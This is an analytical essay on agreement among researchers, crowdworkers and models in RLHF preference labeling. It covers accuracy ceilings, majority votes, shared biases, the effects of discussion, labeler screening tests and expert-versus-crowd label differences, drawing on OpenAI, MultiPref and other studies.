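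The same items seem to be difficult for very different readers. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) classified texts from 14 political science studies without discussing them. Crowdworkers and language models also disagreed more on the texts that divided these three authors. This pattern would not appear if everyone made errors independently and with the same probability on every text.

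The first model can accommodate this if people make more mistakes on harder comparisons. The researchers' average accuracy is then at most 84 percent, assuming that all of them are equally accurate on any given comparison. If they also do at least as well as guessing on every comparison, their average accuracy is at least 73 percent.

### Using the cap to check a model

A reward model that correctly predicted individual researchers' choices much more than 84 percent of the time on comparisons like OpenAI's would be suspicious. Its training data might have included the test labels, for example. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) develops this kind of check for classification in general. The best achievable accuracy can be estimated from the share of labelers who choose each answer, and the estimate improves as more people label each item.

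With only a few labelers, an estimate of one label's accuracy can be far too high if each labeler's own vote counts toward the majority. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' preferences between AI-generated designs, has five votes per pair and reports a ceiling of 74.1 percent, which it describes as the accuracy of one rater against the majority of the other four. But its formula is the share of all five votes that went to the winner, so each rater is compared with a majority that includes their own vote. Five people flipping coins would average 69 percent on this formula, so the 74.1 percent isn't comparable with a two-person agreement rate of 73 percent.

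The cap also depends on what the model has to predict. Suppose people split 70 to 30 on every pair. A model that always picks the more popular output would match one person's label 70 percent of the time and the majority label of five people 84 percent of the time.

### What OpenAI's majority labels suggest

A majority vote among several people removes many labeling mistakes if the mistakes are independent. But it removes none if the disagreements all come from toss-ups, because the majority of three coin flips is as random as a single flip.

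In the 2020 training data, Stiennon and colleagues found that a labeler agreed with a researcher 72 percent of the time, on comparisons that enough people had answered, and with another labeler also 72 percent of the time. Under the independent-error model, both rates fit if labelers and researchers are all right 83 percent of the time. The majority of three labelers is right with probability

$$q^3 + 3q^2(1-q) = 0.92$$

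and should match a researcher 78 percent of the time. The same calculation is possible for pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter model:

| Comparisons | One labeler matches a researcher | Majority label, if errors are independent | Majority label, if items are unanimous or toss-ups | Majority label, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | 72% | 78% | 72% | 77% |
| Pairs from the 1.3-billion-parameter model | 77% | 82–85% | 77% | 84 ± 3% |

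The second row gives a range because the two estimates of labelers' accuracy, 90 and 81 percent, conflict. That row includes some majorities of more than three people, which should raise the prediction slightly.

Both results are close to what we would expect if labelers made errors independently, and a pure mix of unanimous comparisons and toss-ups fits them badly. The evidence isn't overwhelming, because Stiennon and colleagues give no margins of error for the 72 and 77 percent, and the seven-point rise in the second row is a little under two standard errors. In the ImageReward study, researchers also agreed more with the labelers' majority than with a single labeler, though the study's table of rates may contain an error.

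The split can still vary a lot between comparisons without contradicting these results. For example, if people split 90 to 10 on half of the training comparisons and 74 to 26 on the other half, two people agree 72 percent of the time and the majority vote of three people matches a fourth person's choice 77 percent of the time, as observed. The best possible prediction of one person's choice is then correct 82 percent of the time, near the top of the 72 to 83 percent range that 72 percent agreement allows.

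### Why this can't separate mistakes from taste

A majority label from three people also matches a new person's label more often than a single label does, even when nobody makes mistakes. If 84 percent of people sincerely prefer one output, the majority of three is more likely than one person to choose it. The majority label is therefore more typical, but it may not be more correct.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that if a dataset contains only anonymous choices between two outputs, with no option to abstain, the labels on a comparison show how the group splits but not why. A 50–50 split could mean that everyone is torn and would answer differently on another day, that half the people firmly prefer each output, or that nobody has a preference and everyone has to guess. An 84–16 split is also ambiguous, since it could come from 68 percent of people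 who prefer the first output and 32 percent who have no preference and choose at random. Collecting more labels of the same kind doesn't resolve the ambiguity in either case.

Hidden ties are less of a problem for OpenAI's 2020 rates, which leave out ties, than for its 2019 rates.

Asking the same person again separates the first two explanations. Saravanan and colleagues show that the stable part of disagreement is proportional to a simple gap:

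$$\text{disagreement between two people} - \text{one person's disagreement with themselves}$$

OpenAI's researchers disagreed with each other 27 percent of the time. They could estimate how much of that disagreement came from stable differences between them by relabeling the same comparisons a few months later. If each researcher changed 27 percent of their own answers, there would be no sign of stable differences. If they changed 15 percent, stable differences would account for the other 12 points. If they changed none, all of the disagreement would be stable. This assumes that their earlier answers don't influence the new ones. A researcher who remembers an earlier answer will tend to repeat it, which would make random choices look like firm preferences.

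Stable differences between researchers may come from something other than taste. Saravanan and colleagues point out that two people may consistently apply different criteria or understand the task differently. For example, one researcher might always penalize a small factual error more heavily than the other because the instructions don't specify how much it should count.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that labels range from stable preferences to answers with no preference behind them, and that the field lacks tools to tell where a given label falls in that range. Collecting repeated labels and letting labelers abstain would be a first step, but these methods measure how a group of people responds and reveal little about any single label.

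### Whether researchers and labelers share a standard

Agreement rates can reveal more when there are two groups. For each comparison, let *r* be the share of researchers who would choose the first output minus the share who would choose the second, and let *l* be the same quantity for labelers. The chance-corrected rates are then:

- two researchers: the average of *r*²
- two labelers: the average of *l*²
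- a labeler and a researcher: the average of *rl*

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a standard result about averages of products,

$$\text{average of } rl \;\le\; \sqrt{(\text{average of } r^2)\times(\text{average of } l^2)}$$

So corrected agreement between the groups can't exceed the square root of the product of the two within-group rates. It reaches this cap if labelers lean the same way as researchers on every comparison but less strongly by a constant factor, as they would if they judged by the same standard but less carefully. If the groups judge by different standards, *r* and *l* sometimes have opposite signs and agreement falls below the cap. The same cap applies with four options.

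Wong, Paritosh and Aroyo (2021), in *Cross-replication Reliability*, divide observed agreement by this cap to compare groups of crowdworkers in Mexico City, Budapest and Kuala Lumpur who judged facial expressions in videos. They adapted this ratio from the psychologist Charles Spearman's 1904 correction for correlations between noisy measurements.

Five sets of comparisons have all three rates. The figures below are corrected for chance, and for LIMA they assume that nobody called a tie:

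| Comparisons | Two researchers | Two labelers | Cap between groups | Labeler and researcher, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI 2019, sentiment | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI 2019, Reddit summaries | 0.48 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.17 |
| OpenAI 2020, Reddit summaries | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.42 | 0.54 |
| LIMA, chat replies | 0.56 | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| ImageReward, images | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.36 | 0.31 |

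Agreement between researchers and labelers is far below the cap only on the 2019 summaries. If the labelers had shared the researchers' standard and been uniformly noisier, Ziegler and colleagues should have matched them on about 52 percent of those comparisons. They matched on 38 percent, about two and a half standard errors lower. On sentiment, the gap is small enough to be chance, so those labelers may have applied the same standard as the researchers, but less carefully. Judging which continuation is happiest leaves less room for different ideas of quality than judging which summary is best.

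The 2019 result depends on the labeler rates in the study's appendix, which are more likely to be correct than those in its main text. With the main-text rates, summaries would be almost at their cap (0.28 against a cap of 0.29), and the shortfall would be in sentiment instead (0.17 against a cap of 0.35).

Agreement between the groups can also fall short of the cap when they share a standard and never favor opposite outputs, but find different comparisons difficult. Suppose researchers are unanimous on 48 percent of comparisons, labelers are unanimous on 28 percent, all of them among the researchers' 48 percent, and everyone guesses on their group's remaining comparisons. Corrected agreement between the groups would then be 0.28, well under the cap of 0.37. The observed 0.17 is below 0.28 by only about one and a half standard errors, so the agreement rates alone make a different standard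 likely but don't prove it.

In 2020, agreement between labelers and researchers was above the cap. That would be impossible if all three rates described the same comparisons and large groups of people, but they probably don't. The rates may cover different comparisons, only a few researchers took part, and OpenAI kept labelers partly because they agreed with the researchers. The excess is about two standard errors, so chance may also have contributed. Nothing in these rates suggests that the 2020 labelers used a different standard.

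If a project never measured how often its researchers agreed with each other, it is risky to calculate a minimum rate by running the inequality backward. In the 2020 figures, the other two rates imply that the researchers agreed with each other at least 88 percent of the time, but they actually agreed 73 percent of the time.

### When everyone makes the same mistake

All the accuracy estimates above assume that people's mistakes are independent, or at least that most people aren't wrong together. The agreement formula can't be used to check this, because it gives 73 percent agreement whether two researchers are each right 84 percent of the time or only 16 percent.

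A shared bias can matter even when it is much less extreme than that. Suppose two researchers are each right 84 percent of the time on four fifths of comparisons. On the remaining fifth, the worse output has some appealing feature, such as a confident tone, that leads each researcher to choose it 90 percent of the time. They then agree on 75 percent of all comparisons instead of 73, but their accuracy falls from 84 percent to 69. Taking the majority label of three such researchers raises the error rate on the misleading fifth from 90 percent to 97.

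Discussion can create the same kind of dependence. OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had discussed, and the independent-error formula would give them an accuracy of 97 percent. But if one researcher persuades the other, they agree even when the first was wrong, so the formula can overstate their accuracy.

Comparing the groups reveals a bias only if one group has it and the other doesn't. In 2019, OpenAI's researchers noticed the labelers' preference for copied sentences because they didn't share it. If they had shared it, they would have agreed with the labelers more often, and the comparison would have given them no reason to look further.

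## Why do researchers disagree, and what raises their agreement?

Two researchers may choose different outputs because the outputs are almost equally good, because each is better in a different way, because one researcher would answer differently on another day, or because the researchers hold different principles about what makes an output good. Nobody has measured how much each reason contributes to disagreement among RLHF researchers. Most of the evidence comes from other people, including crowdworkers, hired experts and psychiatrists.

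### Outputs that are nearly equal

Under the formula behind reward models, people choose the higher-scoring of two outputs more often as the gap between the scores grows. If two people choose independently with the probabilities the formula gives, they agree about 65 percent of the time when the gap is 1.2 and about 80 percent when it is 2.1. A modest change in how close the outputs are could therefore produce the whole range of agreement between OpenAI's hardest and easiest pairs in 2020. This doesn't prove that closeness was the reason, because OpenAI had no measure of it separate from people's choices.

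Some teams that build test sets remove close pairs. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests reward models that judge answers to questions about images. Three hired experts compared each pair of long, open-ended answers and could call the two about equal. The team dropped a pair if most of the experts called it equal or if all three disagreed. Like leaving out ties, this raises agreement without improving anyone's judgment.

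Two outputs can seem close because they are nearly equal in every way or because they have opposite strengths. A small edit can help show which is true. Suppose two researchers disagree about a pair of summaries, and someone then fixes an awkward phrase in one of them. If the summaries were nearly equal, both researchers should now prefer the edited one. But if one researcher cares most about accuracy and the other about coverage, the edit will rarely change either person's mind.

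### Qualities that people have to trade off

Ziegler and colleagues struggled to weigh one quality against another consistently when they labeled summaries themselves. They doubt that averaging more labels would solve all the resulting problems. They suggest, but did not test, asking people to describe what is wrong with a summary or to correct it. People who disagree about which fault is worst may still agree that each fault is real.

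Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, asked crowdworkers separately which reply was more helpful and which was safer. For a prompt about how to become a serial killer, a detailed answer is more helpful, but a refusal is safer. A labeler who has to pick a single better reply must decide how much helpfulness and safety each count.

| Question | Agreement between crowdworkers | Corrected for chance |
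|---|---|---|
| Which reply is more helpful? | 69.00% | 0.38 |
| Which reply is safer? | 66.53% | 0.33 |
| Which reply is better overall? | 61.65% | 0.23 |

The researchers also approved more of the crowdworkers' labels when the questions were separate, at least 90 percent compared with less than 80 percent for a single question. However, 90 percent was also their threshold for accepting work. They checked at least a tenth of each batch and accepted the batch only if they agreed with 90 percent of the labels they checked. The lower figure is more informative because it suggests that work on the single question would often have failed this check.

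Approval also seems easier to get than an independent match, so the approval rate shouldn't be read as labeler-researcher agreement. If two crowdworkers each matched a researcher's own choice on 90 percent of two-way comparisons, they would match each other on at least 80 percent. These crowdworkers matched each other on only 67 to 69 percent. The researchers may have seen each answer and approved it if it was reasonable, or the checks may have included easier labels, such as whether a reply was safe at all.

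Asking about helpfulness and harm separately still leaves a trade-off between them. Dai and colleagues train one model to score helpfulness and another to score harm, then train the assistant to be as helpful as possible while keeping its average harm score under a limit. The researchers settle the trade-off once, by choosing the limit, instead of leaving it to each crowdworker on every comparison. Researchers who would have disagreed about individual replies may disagree about the limit instead.

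Yasunaga and colleagues narrowed the question they asked their experts. In pilot rounds, some experts had objected to details that nobody could settle, such as whether the liquid on a garage floor in a photo was water or oil. The revised instructions told them to focus on major errors and omissions. The share of answers on which all three experts agreed about correctness then rose from 61 to 75 percent. Agreement between pairs of experts therefore rose from 74 to 83 percent, because when three people split on a yes-or-no question, one of the three possible pairs still agrees. For choices between two answers, a rate that the paper calls "non-disagreement" and does not define rose from 63 to 75 percent.

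This was not a controlled trial. The experts may have had more practice by the later round, and the paper doesn't report whether both rounds used the same items. The new instructions also made the question easier. That is legitimate if small faults don't matter for the project, but a reward model trained on such labels will learn little about small faults.

### People who disagree with themselves

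Two people who each judge similar items inconsistently will often disagree with each other, even if their judgments are the same on average. In *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) looked for this inconsistency in two public datasets, whose annotators are not RLHF researchers. PRISM annotators score AI replies on a 100-point scale, and PluriHarms annotators score how harmful a prompt is. Ghafouri and colleagues compared the scores that the same annotator gave to two similar items, and called them inconsistent if they were at least 15 points apart.

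| Dataset | Inconsistent pairs | Median person's share of inconsistent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 136 of 683 (20%) | 56% |
| PluriHarms | 240 of 673 (36%) | 37% |

In PRISM, only 20 percent of similar pairs received conflicting scores, but the median annotator gave conflicting scores on more than half of the similar pairs they had rated. The most inconsistent annotators must have rated few similar pairs, and someone who rated only one pair has a personal rate of either 0 or 100 percent. The 20 percent figure is therefore a better estimate of how often scores conflict.

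In four of the seven prompt pairs behind the PluriHarms results, one prompt is more harmful than the other, so different scores are correct. In the three pairs with the same meaning, a person's two scores were more than 15 points apart 29 percent of the time. One person gave the maximum harm score of 100 to a request for ways to override a reactor's safety controls, and 0 to a reworded version.

In PRISM, 44 of the inconsistent pairs involved an identical prompt and reply. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three separate occasions. Ghafouri and colleagues judged that in 25 of the 44 pairs, the content gave people no real basis for a preference.

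RLHF researchers mostly choose between outputs. Choices may be steadier than scores, which drifted when OpenAI tried them for its 2019 study. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that comparing two concrete outputs is sometimes more direct, and they expect preferences to be stable when one output is clearly better. They found that people often contradict themselves when giving scores, but their figures don't measure how often a researcher would reverse a choice.

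Individual annotators' inconsistency also may not average out across a group. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half. Part of that gap could come from the scale, because a person who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic, political and psychological traits explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a project could not easily screen for consistent annotators in advance.

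Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that working conditions could shift many labelers' choices in the same direction. Someone who has spent weeks reading distressing material might start to favor replies that offer immediate comfort. If 20 percent of labels come from people under such strain, and the strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to choose the comforting reply, the overall preference for that reply rises by 3 points. Collecting more labels under the same conditions won't remove the shift. Colleagues under the same strain might even agree with each other more often. The paper includes a plan for testing this hypothesis but no measurements.

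### Differences of principle

In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) found signs that three certified psychiatrists, who were not RLHF researchers, held firm but different standards. The psychiatrists spent 90 minutes going over the rating scales and practicing together. Each then independently rated the same 360 AI replies to invented mental health messages. They scored each reply on eight factors, using five-point scales, without knowing which model had written it.

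The table gives two measures of how well their ratings matched. The intraclass correlation is the share of variation in the ratings that comes from real differences between replies, and by a common convention, values below 0.40 are poor. Krippendorff's alpha measures agreement after correcting for chance, and it falls below 0 when people disagree more than they would by chance.

| Factor | Intraclass correlation | Krippendorff's alpha |
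|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.131 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.209 |
| All factors together | 0.269 | 0.147 |

The boundaries factor covers how clearly a reply acknowledges the AI's limits. One psychiatrist gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2. Another gave 170 replies a 4, including 163 that the first had given a 2. In interviews afterward, the first psychiatrist said a high score required the reply to explicitly remind the user that it came from an AI and not a professional. The second was satisfied if the reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. More practice with the scale would not have resolved the disagreement,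 because both psychiatrists understood the scale but wanted different things from the AI.

Differences in strictness matter less when people choose between outputs. But the psychiatrist who gave almost every reply a 2 for boundaries would have seen no difference on that factor between most pairs of replies, and if forced to choose, might have picked almost at random. The low correlations therefore can't be converted into a rate of agreement on comparisons.

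Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists' disagreement is principled and not measurement error. I find that convincing for boundaries and less so for the other factors. Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so we can't tell how much they would have disagreed with themselves. They were also interviewed after rating the replies, and may have described a more coherent approach than they followed.

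The paper also contradicts itself about the harm scales. Its methods section makes 5 the best score, but its analysis treats 5 as the most harmful. The psychiatrist who was strictest about boundaries saw the most harm if 5 means most harmful, which would fit the idea of a single demanding outlook, but the least harm if 5 means best.

### What discussion changes

OpenAI's researchers agreed about 95 percent of the time on comparisons they had discussed. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) ran a more informative test in *EditScore* while building EditReward-Bench, a benchmark for reward models that judge edited images. Their annotators were experts in generative AI, so they were more like RLHF researchers than the psychiatrists or crowdworkers were, although the paper doesn't identify them as its authors. The annotators ranked five edited versions of an image and could place versions of similar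 quality in the same tier.

For the test, four experts each ranked a set of samples alone. Eight experts also ranked the samples in four pairs, and each pair talked until it agreed on a ranking. The rates below are for full agreement only, apparently among all four experts or all four pairs.

| What they judged | Single experts | Pairs after discussion | Rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
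| Whether the edit follows the instruction | 90.29% | 93.33% | 3.04 |
| Whether the rest of the image stays the same (consistency) | 82.88% | 95.00% | 12.12 |
| Overall quality | 79.06% | 90.32% | 11.26 |

Agreement is lowest for overall quality in both columns, as expected if people weigh the separate qualities differently. The consistency rates match counts of 92 out of 111 items for single experts and 133 out of 140 for pairs. If those items are independent, the rise in consistency is about three standard errors and probably real. The 3-point rise for following the instruction could easily be chance.

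Luo and colleagues think discussion helped because a single person easily overlooks slight changes to the background. Their design gives this explanation some support, because they compared pairs that had not talked to other pairs. Four experts fully agreed on 83 percent of items, while full agreement between pairs was 95 percent. If each expert is right independently with the same probability, the 83 percent figure implies that each is right about 95 percent of the time. Full agreement between pairs would then stay at 83 percent if one partner, chosen at random, always gave in to the other, and would rise to 99 percent if partners caught every mistake that only one of them had made.

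However, discussion may not explain all of the improvement. Pairs usually took longer than single experts, who might also have found more flaws with more time. Each pair also had two people looking for flaws, and no group combined two experts' findings without discussion. Deference could also raise agreement between pairs if the more careful partner usually prevailed.

OpenAI's 95 percent figure is harder to interpret because it seems to describe agreement between researchers who had talked to each other. One may have pointed out an invented fact that the other had missed, or given in to a more senior or more stubborn colleague. They may also have agreed on a new convention, such as treating a small factual error as worse than a missing detail. Research teams need conventions to write instructions, but another team could reasonably adopt the opposite one.

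Jafari and colleagues similarly object to settling expert disagreements by discussion. They argue that if experts talk until they share a position, their ratings measure the group's conformity rather than each expert's judgment. Dai and colleagues also did not require complete agreement from their crowdworkers, partly because doing so could add the researchers' own biases to the data.

When two researchers settle on an answer together, their labels are closer to one independent label than two, whatever their reason for agreeing. Counting them as two makes the results look more precise than they are. A team can avoid this by recording each researcher's private choice before discussion and by having separate groups discuss the same comparisons.

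### How to separate corrected mistakes from deference

In a better experiment, researchers would first label every comparison privately. For a random third of the comparisons, pairs of researchers would then discuss their choices. For another third, each would see their partner's choice but not the reasons for it. For the rest, each would reconsider the comparison alone for as long as a discussion usually takes. Everyone would then label all the comparisons again privately. A month later, they would relabel the same comparisons alone, along with some new ones.

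Some comparisons should include a planted fault that anyone can check, such as an invented fact in a summary. The possible effects of discussion would then leave different traces:

| Main effect of discussion | Planted faults | Agreement with other pairs | Relabeling after a month | New comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People notice what they missed | They catch more | Rises | They keep their new choices | Little change |
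| People defer to their partner | They catch few more | Little change | Many return to their original choices | Little change |
| Partners adopt a convention | They catch few more | Little change, or falls | They keep their new choices | Partners agree more with each other, but not with other pairs |

If seeing a partner's choice raises agreement as much as a full discussion does, hearing the partner's reasons probably added little. If agreement rises just as much when researchers look again on their own, they mostly needed more time.

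About 270 comparisons in each third would give an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between 73 and 83 percent agreement, before allowing for differences between researchers. The experiment would also need several pairs of researchers, since one persuasive person could otherwise determine the result.

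## Can researcher labels serve as the standard for labelers and models?

Researcher labels can serve as the standard for hiring labelers if the test is long and its cutoff allows for researchers' mistakes. The labels work less well for deciding whether a model can replace people, because a model can agree with researchers as often as researchers agree with each other and still make a different kind of mistake.

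### What a test against one researcher can detect

If researchers' errors are independent, their 73 percent agreement in OpenAI's 2020 study implies that each of them picks the better summary 84 percent of the time. A labeler who is right with probability *q* then matches one researcher's labels at the rate

$$A = 0.84q + 0.16(1-q) = 0.16 + 0.68q$$

| Labeler's accuracy | Expected score against one researcher |
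|---|---|
| 100% | 84% |
| 90% | 77% |
| 84% (another researcher) | 73% |
| 75% | 67% |
| 50% (guessing) | 50% |

The researcher's mistakes count against the labeler, so even a perfect labeler seems to get about one comparison in six wrong. These mistakes also shrink the differences between labelers' scores. If one labeler is right 90 percent of the time and another is right 75 percent of the time, the first scores only 10 points higher instead of 15.

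InstructGPT's cutoff for job candidates was 75 percent agreement with researchers. Solving the formula for *q* gives 0.59/0.68, so a candidate needs an accuracy of about 87 percent, higher than the researcher's own, to expect a score of 75 percent. A second researcher who took the test would score 73 percent on average and fail more often than not.

The 75 percent cutoff looks even stranger if people disagree only because some comparisons are toss-ups. In that case, nobody can expect to match a researcher more than 73 percent of the time, and any candidate who reaches 75 percent does so by luck.

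Luck matters a lot on a short test even if the errors are independent. With a cutoff of 75 percent, the chances of a wrong decision are roughly:

| Test items | A labeler who is right 90% of the time fails | A labeler who is right 75% of the time passes |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 35% | 11% |
| 100 | 26% | 5% |
| 200 | 20% | 1% |
| 400 | 13% | Under 0.1% |

Adding items quickly reduces the chance of accepting the less accurate labeler. It reduces the chance of rejecting the more accurate one much more slowly, because that labeler's expected score is only two points above the cutoff. Lowering the cutoff to 72 percent helps more. With 200 items, the test would then reject the more accurate labeler about 3 percent of the time and accept the less accurate one about 8 percent of the time.

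Real tests may be much shorter than that. *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help* (2021) cites a rule of thumb that the number of test questions should be the square root of the number of labels a worker provides. OpenAI's 2020 dataset averages about 800 comparisons per contractor, so the rule gives 28 test questions each. If a test of that length were graded against one researcher's labels with a 75 percent cutoff, it would fail about 30 percent of the labelers who are right 90 percent of the time and pass about a quarter of those who are right 75 percent of the time. The rule is meant for questions with known answers, which preference comparisons don't have.

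None of this shows that InstructGPT's screening was too strict. The 84 percent figure comes from pairs of Reddit summaries by a single model, whereas InstructGPT's candidates ranked several outputs for customers' prompts, which could be easier or harder to judge. If the researchers were right about those outputs 90 percent of the time, a candidate would need to be right 81 percent of the time to agree with them on 75 percent of the labels. If the researchers were right 95 percent of the time, the candidate would need to be right 78 percent of the time. The team also treated 75 percent as a soft cutoff and considered other evidence alongside the score.

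### Better reference labels

If three researchers label each test item independently, their majority label is right 93 percent of the time (0.84³ + 3 × 0.84² × 0.16). Another option is to have two researchers label each item and drop the items on which they disagree. The remaining labels are right 96 percent of the time, because a wrong label is kept only if both researchers make the same mistake.

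The table gives the length a test needs so that, with the best cutoff, it wrongly rejects 5 percent of labelers who are right 90 percent of the time and wrongly accepts 5 percent of those who are right 75 percent of the time:

| Reference label | Accuracy of the label | Expected scores of the two labelers | Test items | Researcher labels needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One researcher | 84% | 77% and 67% | 206 | 206 |
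| Majority of three researchers | 93% | 85% and 72% | 107 | 321 |
| Two researchers who agree | 96% | 87% and 73% | 84 | 230 |
| Always right | 100% | 90% and 75% | 65 | – |

Majority labels halve the length of the test, but they require more work from researchers than labeling twice as many items once. The extra work can still be worthwhile because researchers label the test set only once, while every candidate has to take the test. A team that hires 80 people saves about 8,000 paid comparisons. However, if a team reuses a small set, workers start to recognize the questions and point them out to each other.

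The calculation that favors dropping disagreements assumes that every comparison is equally hard. In practice, the items that remain are easier than average, so candidates score higher on the test than they will on the job. If the disagreements come from comparisons with no clearly better response, neither method works as well as calculated, because many of the resulting labels are still random.

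Reference labels can also be unreliable because the same person may answer differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons of assistant replies after three days and preferred the same reply 68 percent of the time. The rate was 73.9 percent when they had first rated one reply much better and 58.6 percent when they had rated it slightly better, so the team tested its models only on the strong preferences. These percentages correspond to 34 of 46 and 17 of 29 comparisons, and the difference could be due to chance. A research team could check its own labels by having each researcher relabel the test items after a few days, then keep only the items that each researcher answers the same way twice.

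Choosing whom to hire also depends on how precisely a team knows each person's accuracy. *Cheaper and Better* (2015) simulated 31 workers labeling 1,000 items with two possible answers, using 10 test questions per worker. A selection method that penalized uncertainty about a worker's accuracy chose fewer than ten workers, and their combined labels were more accurate than those of a larger group that used the whole budget. Every selection method improved with more test questions.

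### Whose standard the labels express

A researcher's labels can be useful for hiring even if they aren't true. If a company wants labelers to apply its definition of a good summary, the people who wrote the definition are the natural people to show how to apply it. A newspaper similarly tests copy editors against its house style without claiming that its comma rules are facts. On this view, the 84 percent measures how reliably one researcher applies the team's shared standard, and the calculations above stay the same.

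Labels from outside the workforce can also expose habits that labelers share, such as the 2019 labelers' preference for copied sentences. Testing those labelers against their own majority labels would probably have missed this preference.

The objection is that a high score shows only that someone judges like a few people at one company. Ouyang and colleagues accept this for InstructGPT, which they describe as partly aligned to their own preferences and, by proxy, to OpenAI's. They don't claim that researchers, labelers or customers are the right source of preferences. They say they aimed to show that the method can align a model to one particular group for one application. For text that mostly affects a minority group, they suggest giving more weight to labelers from that group. Screening labelers for agreement with the researchers could work against that by rejecting people who would have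 noticed something the researchers missed.

A single reference label also hides cases where several answers are acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 20 Malaysian participants judged whether AI responses to prompts about local life were acceptable. Each of the 107 prompts had three responses and three judges. On 79 percent of the prompts, most of the judges accepted at least two responses, so choosing a single winner would discard a response that most judges accepted.

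The 79 percent is weak support for Chua and colleagues' interpretation that the result reflects several coherent points of view. Participants accepted 65 percent of responses (625 of 963). If they had accepted responses at random at that rate, about 80 percent of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The participants' written reasons are better evidence. People can also find two responses acceptable and still agree on which is better, so the result is most relevant to tests that treat every response except the winner as wrong.

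Testing labelers against researchers makes sense if the labelers' job is to extend the researchers' judgment, but if they are meant to contribute their own knowledge or values, the test penalizes them for doing so. A team could instead use researcher labels only for items with a checkable fault, such as an invented fact, and let labelers differ on the rest.

### Experts and crowdworkers in MultiPref

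Many individual labels change with the choice of reference group. The public dataset MultiPref has 10,461 comparisons between the outputs of six models. Two crowdworkers and two experts labeled each comparison on a five-point scale. The experts were hired for their subject knowledge and were not the researchers who built the dataset. The two experts gave different answers on 50.1 percent of the comparisons.

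Jha therefore focused on the 2,885 comparisons where the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers did too. Even there, the experts and crowdworkers gave different labels 23.6 percent of the time, counting ties, and picked opposite winners 9.2 percent of the time.

The 9.2 percent may reflect ordinary disagreement between individuals as much as a difference between experts and crowdworkers, because two pairs of people from the same group would also sometimes agree on opposite winners. If everyone were right 84 percent of the time, with independent errors and no ties, this would happen on about 7 percent of the comparisons where the two people in each pair agreed. MultiPref's annotators probably agreed less than that assumption implies, since *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) puts their chance-corrected agreement at 0.28 on a sample of 300 comparisons. Checking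 two pairs of experts against each other would settle the question, but each comparison has only one pair of experts.

Jha also asked three language models to judge a sample of the comparisons, showing each pair in both orders. On comparisons where a model gave the same answer in both orders, all three agreed more with the crowdworkers' label:

| Judge | Agreement with experts | Agreement with crowdworkers | Difference in points |
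|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 46.9% | 53.8% | 6.9 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 42.7% | 47.9% | 5.2 |
| Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 43.2% | 46.9% | 3.7 |

With the inconsistent answers included, the differences shrink to between 2.2 and 4.3 points, and two of the three are no longer clearly above zero. The cause of the differences is unknown. Jha first suspected noise in the judges but withdrew this explanation because the most consistent judge had the smallest gap. Jha also suggests that the models' training data may have come mostly from crowdworkers, but couldn't test this. One group's labels may simply be less noisy, since any competent judge agrees more with cleaner labels. Whatever the cause, a claim that a model "agrees with humans" 50 percent of the time is incomplete unless it specifies which group of humans was used.

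Jha nevertheless got the same ranking of the six models with the experts' labels as with the crowdworkers', because differences on individual comparisons largely canceled out in the averages. But this was partly luck. Switching between the groups' labels moved a model's win rate by about 2 points, and two of the models were only 0.8 points apart, with a 38 percent chance of swapping ranks. When Jha resampled the comparisons, at least one model changed rank 28 percent of the time. With ten models spread over the same range of win rates, the estimated chance of a rank change is 86 percent, and with twenty models a change is almost certain.

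### When a model agrees with people as often as they agree with each other

Suppose a model picks the better output in 84 percent of comparisons, and its mistakes all come when the worse output is longer. If researchers are also right 84 percent of the time and their mistakes are unrelated to length, the model matches a researcher 73 percent of the time (0.84 × 0.84 + 0.16 × 0.16), as often as a second researcher would.

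The model would still be a poor replacement for researchers. Researchers' mistakes are scattered, so a majority vote of three researchers removes more than half of those mistakes. Running the model three times removes none of its mistakes, and a reward model trained on its labels would learn to reward length. A team can see this difference only by breaking agreement down by type of comparison. On the pairs with a long, bad output, this model would match a researcher only 16 percent of the time.

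The overall comparison can also make a model look too good when models and people are measured differently. Research teams often compare how often a model matches the majority label with how often two individuals agree. Two researchers agree 73 percent of the time, but a model exactly as accurate as one researcher, with independent errors, would match the majority label of three other researchers 79 percent of the time, so it would look better than human.

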